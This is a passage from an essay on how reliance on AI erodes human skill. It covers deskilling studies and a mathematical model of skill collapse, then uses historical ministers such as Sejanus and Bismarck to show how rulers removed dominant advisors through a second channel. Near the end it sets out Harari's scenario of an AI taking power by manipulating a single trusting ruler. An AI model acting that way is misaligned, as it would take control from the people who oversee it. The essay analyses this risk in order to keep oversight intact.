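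A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after.

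The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven had up to two years in which ordinary learning could have hidden a decline.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is removed. That would make sense if the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, since people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget much in three months.

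Other evidence is also fairly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, although it covered only six doctors and used existing records. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a search of the medical literature for direct evidence of deskilling found only the Polish study.

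Colonoscopy may be a poor guide to what happens when people hand a whole task to AI. A doctor using detection AI still gets plenty of practice because she steers the camera and examines the bowel herself, whereas a ward manager who signs finished rosters gets no practice in drawing them up.

### Students who practiced with a chatbot

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The students, from about fifty classrooms, had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the fall of 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A second group used a version that gave hints, drew on advice from teachers and did not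 reveal the answers. A third group had only the usual materials, such as textbooks.

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that having the AI give hints instead of answers removed the harm to test scores, but did not help students learn more, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. An organization that judges trainees by the work they produce with AI could therefore badly overestimate what they can do without it.

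In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help in the middle phase. After the help was removed, those who had asked for it solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, and people who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

How people use AI seems to matter as much to their skills as whether they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that seems to reflect AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had made the rosters for two elite competitions. One explanation is that the elite programmers used AI to support their practice, while many others used it to avoid practicing.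 Anyone who avoided practicing would have found it hard to qualify for a contest that banned AI.

### Why employers stop training beginners

Beginners in many jobs learn by doing routine work, which is often the first work that employers give to AI. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why an employer might then stop training beginners.

Suppose training a planner takes three years and costs the hospital group one salary a year. Before AI, trainees drew up routine rosters worth 0.8 of a salary each year, so the net cost of training one was only 0.6 of a salary. Once software draws up those rosters, a trainee's work is worth perhaps 0.1 of a salary a year, and the net cost rises to 2.7 salaries. A trained planner is worth 4 salaries more than her pay to whoever employs her, partly because she could take over if the software failed. But there is an even chance that she will leave for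 another hospital, so the group expects to gain only 2 salaries, which is less than the net cost of training her.

The group would have trained her before and will not now. Her skills would still be worth more to the region's hospitals together than the 2.7 it costs to train her, but no single hospital can count on getting the benefit. The directors may also leave her value as a fallback out of the budget, and then even a planner certain to stay might not seem worth training.

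Years can pass before anyone notices the problem. Suppose a neighboring hospital has twelve planners, spread evenly over 30-year careers, and stops recruiting. It still has ten after five years and six after fifteen, by which time their average experience has risen from 15 years to more than 22. A report on staff skills might look better than before, even though the hospital has no one to replace the remaining planners.

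Data on how people use AI at work mostly show how they apply skills they already have, not whether the next generation is learning them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across economies. In 1983, Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants, which former manual operators were running with skills their successors would never have a chance to learn.

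### Losing the ability to recognize bad advice

People often accept bad advice because they are busy or have stopped checking, but they may also become unable to recognize it. A manager who has never drawn up a roster can see that a night shift has no senior nurse, but she probably can't see that the roster will leave the stroke ward short after a public holiday, because that requires knowing what a good planner would have done.

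Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They cite research on programmers who had become so detached from agent-written code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems. They also warn of a feedback loop. Companies train AI systems partly on people's judgments of the systems' work, so reviewers who can no longer spot mistakes may teach the next system to make more of them.

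There is very little direct evidence of this loss. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than they did with no explanation, and their confidence stopped matching their accuracy. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead beginners, but it doesn't show that using AI had made them worse at judging that advice. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%, while people became less confident that they could prove their answers to harder problems were correct. But each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, some people joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group.

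A better study would plant errors in AI advice and test whether the same professionals catch them before and after several years of using AI. Without such a study, the main reason to expect professionals to get worse at catching errors is that judging work usually draws on the same knowledge as doing it. If so, an organization whose staff can no longer do the work without AI also loses the evidence it would need to justify removing the AI.

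### A model in which skill collapses

In March 2026 Park, Kim and Han, electrical engineers in South Korea, published a mathematical model of how people lose skills to AI. *The enrichment paradox* argues that human skill can collapse suddenly once AI becomes good enough, and may then be almost impossible to recover.

The model tracks human capability, H, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1. Capability changes according to

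change in H = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D.

The first part is learning, which comes only from the work people still do themselves (1 − D). Learning is slow when people know very little, because new skills build on old ones, and when they have almost nothing left to learn. The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

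The paper's standard settings are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01. With these settings, a person with a capability of 0.8 gains about 0.005 per step if she delegates 10% of the work and loses about 0.008 per step if she delegates 50%. She breaks even at about 25%.

Delegation changes according to

change in D = γ × (K − H) × D × (1 − D) + δ × D × (1 − D) × average D.

Here K is the AI's capability and H is people's own. People delegate more when K is greater than H, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy one another, with a strength of δ. Under these equations, delegating makes people less capable, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more. As long as K is below 1, there are two stable outcomes: people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or they lose all of it and delegate everything.

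Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with the AI unavailable 5% of the time. When the AI's capability was below 0.80, where 1 means as good as a human expert, human capability stayed above 0.80. Human capability ended at 0.59 when the AI's was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90 and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. The researchers put the threshold for AI capability at about 0.85 because human capability falls most steeply near that point.

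The threshold of 0.85 appears only in the simulations. In the two equations alone, the skilled outcome stays stable until K reaches 1. The simulations add random variation, which pushes some people into the vicious circle early, and the range of tasks AI can do. They also start everyone with a capability of about 0.8. A workforce that started at 0.95 would presumably be harder to push into the vicious circle.

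AI has already passed the threshold by the paper's measure. Park and colleagues average each AI model's scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) and compare them with human scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. But a model that does well on exams can't necessarily do the job, so these figures don't show that doctors' or programmers' skills have been close to collapse since then.

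### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate separately for education, colonoscopy, navigation and flying, using a single measured decline for each. For colonoscopy, they took the Polish result, a relative fall of 21%, and calculated the weekly rate that would produce it in twelve weeks. As they acknowledge, the match is not evidence for their model, because almost any model with an adjustable rate could match one number exactly.

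Some of the numbers also measure something other than loss of skill. The Turkish students who scored 17% lower had learned less of a new topic than their classmates, not forgotten 17% of what they knew. For pilots, the model treats a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

A larger test uses 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. The model fits the scores well with only three adjustable numbers. But it uses the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation, and almost all the scores come from before students had chatbots. The pandemic, curriculum changes and many other things could also have affected the scores. Park and colleagues concede that the data cannot establish the cause, and that current evidence supports the model's rates of decline but not its threshold.

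The claim that lost skill is nearly impossible to recover is weaker still. The paper says that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, and its supplement estimates that going from no skill to half of full capability takes about 2,000 steps. Solving the paper's equation with no delegation gives about 92 steps. The 2,000-step estimate seems to assume that people keep learning at their very slow initial rate, but in the model they learn faster as their skill returns. Another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps. Forgetting 95% of a skill takes about 100 steps if people delegate everything, so relearning is not dramatically slower than forgetting.

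Even 92 steps may be an overestimate, because the model has no outside teachers. In the model, a beginner in a group that has lost its skill can learn almost nothing from others, but the hospital group could hire a retired planner or send trainees to a hospital that still plans by hand. If ε is 0.25 instead of 0.01, the paper's recovery time falls from 77.8 steps to 28. The 0.01 value would be more realistic if every hospital had adopted similar software and nobody anywhere still knew how to plan by hand.

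Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a different model that also has a high-skill and a low-skill outcome. In their model, more people end up with low skill as AI improves, and beginners are especially vulnerable. They present it as a guide to what could happen, not a forecast fitted to data. The low-skill outcome traps people only if they delegate more whenever AI outperforms them. If the share of delegated work stays fixed, skill settles at a single level that depends on the share. An organization that fixed the share by rule could therefore lose some skill without risking a collapse to the low-skill outcome.

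### What regular practice preserves

Park and colleagues used their simulation to estimate what would happen if people had to do some of the work without AI. The table shows the results when the AI's capability is 0.90.

| Share of work done without AI, by rule | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper emphasizes that working without AI 20% of the time, or one day a week, preserves 92% more capability than having no rule. That is correct, but people would still keep only 30.5% of full capability. They would need to do about 40% of the work themselves to keep half their skill, and an organization might decide that this gives up too much of the AI's benefit.

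AI failures also help maintain human skills, because they force people to practice. At the same level of AI capability, human capability ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed and 0.346 if it failed a quarter of the time. Nobody would want a hospital system to fail that often, but planned practice offers the same benefit without relying on unexpected failures.

The exact percentages are only as reliable as the model, but Bainbridge recommended regular practice long before that model existed. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. She also warned that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses to particular faults.

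### Whether supervising AI is skill enough

People have always dropped old skills when better tools arrived, and few accountants regret losing the ability to add long columns of figures in their heads. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a hopeful version of this, in which AI takes over gathering information and doctors get better at complex judgment, checking AI output and adapting it to the patient. The article also warns that trainees who skip the struggle of making their own diagnoses may never develop sound clinical judgment. It offers a framework for thinking about these possibilities but does not measure how common they are.

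Park and colleagues tested a simple version of the hopeful argument by giving people in their model a second skill. People who spent the time they saved on the second skill ended up slightly more capable overall if AI could do only the first, but they lost both skills if AI could do both. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but it shows that the argument depends on people having something useful left to practice.

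Skill at supervising AI could make it much easier to replace one system with another. A hospital manager who knows how to test a rostering system, spot its typical errors and give it the right data can use most of that knowledge with a competing product. She might also recognize sooner that the current system needs replacing. But if the hospital has to work without any AI, because every available system shares the same flaw or none can be trusted during an attack, her supervisory skill won't help her decide which nurses to put on the stroke ward.

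The group doesn't need to preserve every old skill for that day. Six people who can draw up a safe but wasteful roster by hand might be enough to keep the wards open for a month. They would need to practise this regularly with real wards and staff, and some of them should be young enough to train their replacements.

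## Rulers and governments dominated by one advisor

A ruler who wants to remove a powerful minister often has to prepare in secret, because the minister may read his letters, decide who sees him and command his guards. The hospital group, by contrast, can rehearse working without its AI system and announce the date of the change.

Historians have written about many ministers who dominated a ruler or government. Six well-known cases range from Sejanus, the Roman guard commander who died in AD 31, to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who lost his other post, national security advisor, in 1975. In one of the six, the advisors removed the ruler.

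### Sejanus and the emperor's guard

Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the Roman emperor Tiberius, and gathered its scattered units into one camp at the edge of Rome. Tiberius left the city in AD 26 and spent most of his remaining years on the island of Capri. Tacitus wrote in *The Annals* that Sejanus had encouraged the move because he would then control who saw the emperor and, since soldiers carried the mail, most of the emperor's letters.

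The main surviving account of what happened next is Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 58*, written almost two centuries later. Sejanus had won over the Guard and had used favors, promises and threats to win over the senators. Cassius Dio adds that Tiberius's own companions told Sejanus everything the emperor said and did, while nobody told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing.

Tiberius had the right to dismiss Sejanus at any time, but the people who would have to carry out the order might warn Sejanus or obey him instead. Tiberius first sent letters to Rome, some praising Sejanus and some criticizing him. People became unsure of Sejanus's position and started to avoid him, which Cassius Dio says gave Tiberius the courage to act.

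Tiberius then secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and spread a rumor that he would soon share his legal powers with Sejanus. The senators who met on October 18, AD 31, expected to give Sejanus supreme power, according to Humanities' *My Sejanus* (2010). Macro told Sejanus that the emperor's letter contained the promised honor. Once Sejanus had gone in to hear it, Macro showed his commission to the guards outside, promised them money and sent them back to camp. The city's night watch took their place.

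The long letter mixed mild complaints with other business and only at the end asked the senators to put Sejanus under guard. Cassius Dio explains that Tiberius wanted Sejanus dead but feared that an outright order would cause a disturbance. The Senate had him killed the same day. Ancient Roman History 31-14's *Death of Sejanus* emphasizes that the Guard stayed in its camp during the crucial hours, but soldiers later joined the rioting.

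Tiberius also kept ships ready for his escape in case he failed. Cassius Dio reports that Tiberius may have told Macro to bring out an imprisoned member of the imperial family and proclaim him emperor if there was an uprising.

Sejanus's children and many of his associates died in the purge that followed. Cassius Dio writes that senators who had courted Sejanus feared revenge, and that those who had accused others feared people would now see their victims as his. Macro kept the command of the Guard, and the post remained as dangerous as it had been under Sejanus. Six years later Macro helped Caligula become emperor, and Tacitus accuses him of having Tiberius smothered.

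Nobody knows whether Sejanus was plotting against Tiberius. Most of Tacitus's account of his fall is lost, and the historian Champlin questions whether there was a conspiracy. Even if Sejanus had been loyal, Tiberius would have had trouble confirming it, because everyone who could have told him reported to Sejanus.

### The mayors who became kings

The mayor of the palace originally ran the household of the Frankish kings, who ruled much of what is now France, Belgium and western Germany. This role gave him influence over who could approach the king and who received royal land. Later mayors also led armies.

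Nobles could remove a mayor, but the removal did not last. In 673 a mayor called Ebroin stopped the nobles from coming to meet a new king. They feared he would rule in the king's name, so they brought in a rival king and confined Ebroin to a monastery. Two years later the rival king was murdered, and Ebroin left the monastery and fought his way back into office.

After 687 one family held the most important mayoralty almost without a break. When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel did not appoint another, and governed alone until his death four years later. His sons put a new king, Childeric III, on the throne in 743, probably to make their rule look more legitimate. One of the sons, Pippin, later sent envoys to ask the pope whether it was right for kings to have no power. The pope replied that the man who had the power should be king. In 751 the Frankish nobles made Pippin king,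 and he sent Childeric to a monastery. The new dynasty did not appoint mayors.

Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, wrote the best-known description of the last Frankish kings. He said they sat on the throne with long hair and flowing beards and gave ambassadors the answers they had been told to give. Einhard's patrons had good reason to want their predecessors to look useless, and legal records suggest that the kings lost power later than he implied. In about 710, for example, a royal court ruled against a mayor from Pippin's family in a dispute with an abbey over market tolls, so the king was not yet a puppet. By 751, however, Childeric had no army or officials of his own.

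### Lerma and orders in the king's name

Philip III of Spain relied on the Duke of Lerma from the day he became king in 1598. Lerma held two household posts, running the king's private rooms and his stables and travel, which let him stay near Philip indoors and out. He also filled the court with relatives and clients. In 1612 Philip instructed his councils to obey Lerma's orders as if they were the king's.

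Lerma had both real authority and, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, some formal authority, because Philip had shared it with him. An official who received an instruction from Lerma had no right to ask whether the king had seen it.

People Lerma had promoted brought him down. His son, the Duke of Uceda, wanted his place. The king's confessor, Luis de Aliaga, had been Lerma's confessor, but by 1618 he had joined Uceda. As confessor, Aliaga regularly spoke to the king without Lerma present. Philip told Lerma to leave court in October 1618. By then Lerma had persuaded the pope to make him a cardinal, which protected him from prosecution. Lerma's secretary, Rodrigo Calderón, had no such protection and was executed in 1621.

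Uceda became the new favorite, but in November 1618 Philip withdrew the authority he had given Lerma and did not give it to anyone else. Government continued without any obvious breakdown, probably because the councils had still been doing most of the work of governing. The reliance on favorites also continued after Philip died in 1621. His son soon depended on the Count-Duke of Olivares, who stayed in power for more than twenty years.

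Antonio Feros, in *Kingship and Favoritism in the Spain of Philip III* (2000), describes a king who deliberately used a chief minister, Lerma, to help him control slow and divided councils. Earlier historians had described Philip as a lazy king who gave his power away. If Feros is right, Philip depended on Lerma less than contemporaries thought, which would help explain why dismissing him did so little harm.

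### The emperor who abolished the chancellor's office

The Hongwu emperor, who founded China's Ming dynasty in 1368, inherited a system in which a chancellor supervised the ministries and handled their reports. According to the dynasty's official history, his last chancellor, Hu Weiyong, read these reports first and held back any that might damage him.

In 1377 the Hongwu emperor set up a new office to receive reports, and in 1378 he ordered the ministries to stop sending theirs through his chancellor, Hu Weiyong. With this other route in place, he had Hu executed for treason in 1380, abolished the chancellor's office and put the ministries directly under himself. He later forbade his descendants to restore the post and ordered death for anyone who suggested it. The purge of Hu's supposed accomplices lasted more than a decade and killed some 30,000 people, according to traditional figures.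 Modern historians doubt much of the evidence for the plot.

The emperor now had to do the chancellor's work. Over eight days in 1384, he received 1,660 reports covering 3,391 separate matters. That is about 424 matters a day, and spending two minutes on each would have taken him more than fourteen hours a day.

After abolishing the post of chancellor in 1380, the Hongwu Emperor looked for help almost at once. He appointed four elderly scholars as assistants that year and dropped them within two years. In 1382 he named several scholars as grand secretaries, with a low rank and no authority over the ministries. By the 1430s, when a child was on the throne, grand secretaries were routinely drafting the replies that the emperor was supposed to write. From 1572 to 1582 the senior grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, held most of a chancellor's power without the title, running the government for another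 child emperor in alliance with the chief palace eunuch.

The ban on chancellors held for the rest of the dynasty, but officials still gained similar power. Hongwu had abolished the post without finding a lasting way to do its work, and a less energetic emperor could not read four hundred items a day.

### Bismarck's dismissal

Otto von Bismarck led the Prussian government from 1862 and the new German Empire from 1871. His hold on Wilhelm I came from his success and from the fear of what would happen without him. He had no personal army and could not keep visitors from the emperor. When the two disagreed, Bismarck often threatened to resign, and Wilhelm, reminded of what losing him would mean, usually gave way.

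Wilhelm II, who became emperor in 1888 at 29, had less patience and more advisors of his own, including generals, a former tutor and officials in Bismarck's foreign ministry. In early 1890 he and Bismarck quarreled over policy toward workers and socialists. Bismarck then tried to enforce a forgotten 1852 order requiring Prussian ministers to inform the head of government before they reported to the king. Wilhelm demanded that Bismarck withdraw it. He had already told a general, Leo von Caprivi, that he might have to take over as chancellor. In March Wilhelm asked for Bismarck's resignation, and this time the resignation was accepted.

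The ministers carried on without Bismarck, but foreign policy suffered. The secret Reinsurance Treaty of 1887, in which Germany and Russia promised to stay neutral in most wars involving the other, was due to expire in June 1890, and Russia wanted to renew it. Foreign ministry officials told the new chancellor, Caprivi, that the treaty conflicted with Germany's promises to Austria-Hungary and others, and he let it lapse. He reportedly said that Bismarck could juggle five balls while he could manage only two. Bismarck's son Herbert, the foreign secretary, had also resigned, so Caprivi had lost the two people who knew best how the treaty was meant to work.

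France and Russia agreed on a military convention in 1892 and brought it into force by early 1894, leaving Germany with potential enemies on both sides. Historians disagree about how much the lapse of the Reinsurance Treaty contributed. Germany's relations with Russia had been deteriorating for years, and Bismarck had worsened them in 1887 by making it harder for Russia to borrow in Berlin. Even he might not have kept France and Russia apart for much longer.

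Nothing prevented Caprivi from renewing the treaty after Bismarck left office, but he lacked the experience to manage a set of partly conflicting commitments, or to judge whether anyone should. Bismarck had built a foreign policy that suited his own skills, much as managers in Shleifer and Vishny's model choose investments that suit theirs, although there is little sign that he did so to protect his job.

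### Kissinger's two posts

Henry Kissinger became President Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969 and kept the post when he became secretary of state in 1973. As adviser, he oversaw the foreign policy papers that reached the president and chaired committees that compared proposals from different departments. As secretary of state, he also ran one of those departments, so he could present a proposal and preside over the discussion of it.

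Gerald Ford had little foreign policy experience when he replaced Nixon in August 1974, and he asked Kissinger to stay. Foreign leaders knew Kissinger, and several of his negotiations were unfinished. But Ford had other sources of advice, including a defense secretary who often disagreed with Kissinger. In June 1975 a commission created by Congress recommended that the national security adviser hold no other office.

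In November 1975 Ford removed Kissinger as national security advisor but kept him as secretary of state. Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, replaced him. Kissinger considered resigning but stayed until the end of Ford's term. He remained the president's most important advisor on foreign policy, though he no longer won every argument. In early 1976 the new defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, helped block a compromise on nuclear weapons that Kissinger wanted to offer the Soviet Union.

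Ford lost much less by taking away one of Kissinger's jobs than he would have by dismissing him. He kept the knowledge and contacts he needed, and he ended the arrangement that let Kissinger judge his own proposals. Choosing Scowcroft as the replacement made the change smoother, but it also meant that Ford's new adviser had spent two years working for Kissinger.

### What these advisors controlled

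The six cases differ in what each advisor controlled and in whether the ruler had a *second channel*, a way to get information and give orders without going through the advisor.

| Advisor | Information | Access to the ruler | Command over others | Second channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sejanus | Soldiers carried the emperor's letters | Strong control | The Guard | Macro, appointed in secret |
| Mayors of the palace | Ran the royal household | Strong control | Armies and grants of land | None by 751 |
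| Lerma | Gave orders to the councils for the king | Strong control | Relatives and clients at court | Lerma's own son Uceda, and the king's confessor |
| Hu Weiyong | Read ministries' reports first | Weak control | The ministries | Direct reports from 1378 |
| Bismarck | Claimed the right to know what ministers told the king | Weak control | Ministers and diplomats | The emperor's own circle, and Caprivi |
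| Kissinger | Oversaw foreign policy papers | Partial control | Two staffs | Other departments, the White House and Congress |

The advisor controlled information in all six cases but did not always control access, since Hongwu and Wilhelm II could see whomever they liked. Access is probably less important, because a ruler with many visitors may still learn little if the visitors do not know what is in the reports.

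The kind of risk a ruler ran in dismissing an advisor depended on whether the advisor commanded other people. Ford risked bad headlines and stalled negotiations, while Tiberius needed escape ships because Sejanus's soldiers might have fought for their commander. The mayors of the palace had armies and could have ignored a dismissal.

A second channel can bring a ruler evidence against an advisor, and it can also carry out the advisor's removal. The Jewish historian Josephus, who wrote about sixty years after Sejanus's death, says that Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia warned the emperor in a letter, which a trusted slave took to Capri. Some modern historians doubt this story. If it is true, Tiberius needed both Antonia's warning to suspect Sejanus and Macro to remove him.

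The advisor must be unable to watch or block the channel. Hongwu's new office would have been useless if it had sent its reports to Hu. But the channel does not have to be independent from the start. Lerma had chosen the confessor who later helped to bring him down.

Whoever provides the second channel often becomes the next dominant advisor. Macro replaced Sejanus, and Uceda replaced Lerma. In 1617 the fifteen-year-old Louis XIII of France had a captain of the guard kill his mother's favorite, Concino Concini. Louis planned the killing with his falconer, the future Duke of Luynes, who then became the most powerful man at court. Hongwu tried to avoid this by leaving the chancellor's post empty, which increased his own workload.

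Rulers also had to choose between a successor who knew the work and one who owed nothing to the old advisor. Ford chose Scowcroft, who knew Kissinger's work and had been close to him. Caprivi, who succeeded Bismarck, had no ties to Bismarck's foreign policy and little idea how to run it. An organization that replaces an AI system with a newer model from the same supplier makes a choice similar to Ford's.

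### Why an insecure ruler may prefer a mediocre minister

A ruler could try to avoid this problem by appointing ministers who are not competent enough to become dangerous. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, analyzes this choice. In their model, a more competent vizier, or chief minister, is also better at judging when betraying the ruler would benefit him, which makes him riskier to employ.

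In a simplified example, a plotter asks the minister to turn against the ruler. The plotter is either strong enough to succeed with the minister's help or too weak to succeed even with it. A successful betrayal is worth 2 to the minister, and a failed one is worth -3 because the ruler survives and punishes him. Betrayal therefore has a positive expected value for the minister only if the chance that the plotter is strong enough is above 60%.

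The minister judges for himself whether the plotter is strong, and a competent minister is right more often. The table gives the probability that the plotter is strong when the minister thinks he is. The insecure ruler faces strong plotters 30% of the time, and the secure ruler 5% of the time.

| How often the minister judges correctly | Chance he is right to think the plotter strong: insecure ruler | Chance he is right to think the plotter strong: secure ruler |
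|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 7% |
| 70% | 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 63% | 17% |
| 90% | 79% | 32% |

Under the insecure ruler, the two weaker ministers stay loyal because they don't trust their own judgment enough to risk their lives. The two abler ministers betray him whenever they think the plotter is strong. The best minister would bring the ruler down in 27 out of 100 such approaches. The secure ruler can safely employ any of the four, since even the best minister would be wrong about two times in three when he thought a plot would succeed.

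Harsher punishment deters some ministers but not the best informed. If the penalty for a failed betrayal is 10 instead of 3, a minister needs to be 83% sure to betray. The minister who is right 90% of the time now stays loyal, but one who is right 95% of the time would be 89% sure and would still betray. Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler must survive to punish a traitor, and that his promises of reward are only as credible as his willingness to keep them.

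This makes the insecure ruler safer but his government worse. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls the theory a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers another explanation for mediocre ministers, based on what a subordinate could expect if the ruler fell. A talented official may find a good job under the next ruler, so he has less reason to defend the present one. In Zakharov's model, the able minister need not be any better at judging plots.

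Neither account fits the mayors of the palace very well, because Pippin took the throne himself rather than helping a plotter take it. The political scientist Gehlbach, who describes Egorov and Sonin's model as the first of its kind, is working with two colleagues on a model in which the subordinate can try to become the ruler through a palace or military coup.

These models deal with ministers who might betray the ruler. Bismarck and Kissinger never threatened to do that, but they were still hard to remove. A ruler who appoints a mediocre but loyal minister may also come to depend on him if only he knows where the papers are kept.

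### How far to trust the famous cases

Six cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often a dominant advisor becomes hard to remove. Suppose a hundred rulers each rely on one minister for ten years, and ninety of the ministers retire quietly. Historians and playwrights will write mostly about the other ten. Anyone judging by those stories would conclude that relying on one minister usually ends in a crisis. The same bias can also make the problem look rarer than it is, since historians and playwrights may also have written little about a minister who dominated a weak king until both died of old age.

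Contemporaries had reasons to exaggerate a favorite's power. Criticizing a king could be treason, so people who disliked his taxes or wars blamed the minister. The king might welcome this, because he could later dismiss the minister and take credit for putting things right. After a favorite fell, his former friends had an even stronger motive to claim that he had controlled everything and left them no choice. Ancient authors can also differ widely on the same ruler. Classics for All, reviewing a recent book on Tiberius, notes that hostile portraits by Tacitus and Suetonius survive alongside favorable ones by Velleius Paterculus and Philo.

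The historian A. Lloyd Moote, in *Louis XIII, the Just* (1989), describes a French king who took an active part in decisions and a chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, who worked hard to keep his trust. Popular history and Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Three Musketeers* misleadingly portray Richelieu as ruling France from 1624 while a weak king looked on. In November 1630 the king's mother demanded that he dismiss Richelieu, and for a day most of the court believed that he had. Louis then chose to keep Richelieu and had the minister's main rival arrested. This suggests that the king could have removed Richelieu but did not want to, so Richelieu's long tenure is not by itself evidence that the king depended on him.

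The evidence that removal needs a second channel is also weaker than it looks in the table. Almost every ruler has a relative, a confessor or a friendly general, so a historian who knows that the minister fell can nearly always find someone who helped. A fair test would look at rulers before anyone knew whether the minister would fall, record who could reach them without the minister's knowledge, and compare those who removed their ministers with those who tried and failed. It would also have to include rulers like Louis, who had other channels and kept the minister anyway. No one seems to have done this on a large scale.

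A ruler needs a second channel because if all his information and orders pass through one advisor, that advisor will be the first to learn of his own removal and can stop it. The argument rests more on this reasoning than on the number of cases, and it holds whatever happened to Sejanus. Judging by the historical cases, the second channel may be as small as one officer with a letter.

### Harari's comparison with AI

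Yuval Noah Harari has applied the story of Sejanus to AI. In *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, he suggests that an AI could seize power most easily by winning the confidence of "some paranoid Tiberius". In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he adds that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens.

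More systematic evidence supports him on the danger from subordinates. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of them, about two thirds. Popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. These figures cover only rulers who fell, so they do not show how many others became puppets.

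*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in *Reason*, criticizes Harari for blaming the fall of the Roman Republic on poor information networks and leaving out land reform and political brinkmanship. It adds that Julius Caesar rose partly because those networks worked well, since his reports from Gaul kept him famous in Rome. The review also says Harari assumes that nobody will ever take countermeasures against AI. Tiberius successfully took countermeasures against the advisor who dominated his government.

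In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that dictatorships are more exposed than democracies because an AI would need to manipulate only one person. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. Weber made a similar point about absolute monarchs, who could learn only from their officials. Ford's case fits the argument, since he heard from Congress and a rival department as well as from Kissinger.

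A democracy can still lose its other sources of information on a single subject. When American aircraft began bombing Cambodia in March 1969, Nixon and Kissinger hid it from most of Congress. Even the civilian head of the Air Force did not know, and officers falsified the records of the raids.

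## What happened when institutions gave up an AI system

Probably the best-documented case of a large institution deliberately giving up an AI advisor is the US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026, while the military was using it in a war. Unlike Sejanus, whose removal Tiberius had to plan in secret, Claude commanded no soldiers, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could announce the decision on social media and allow six months for the change.

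### How the Pentagon came to depend on one model

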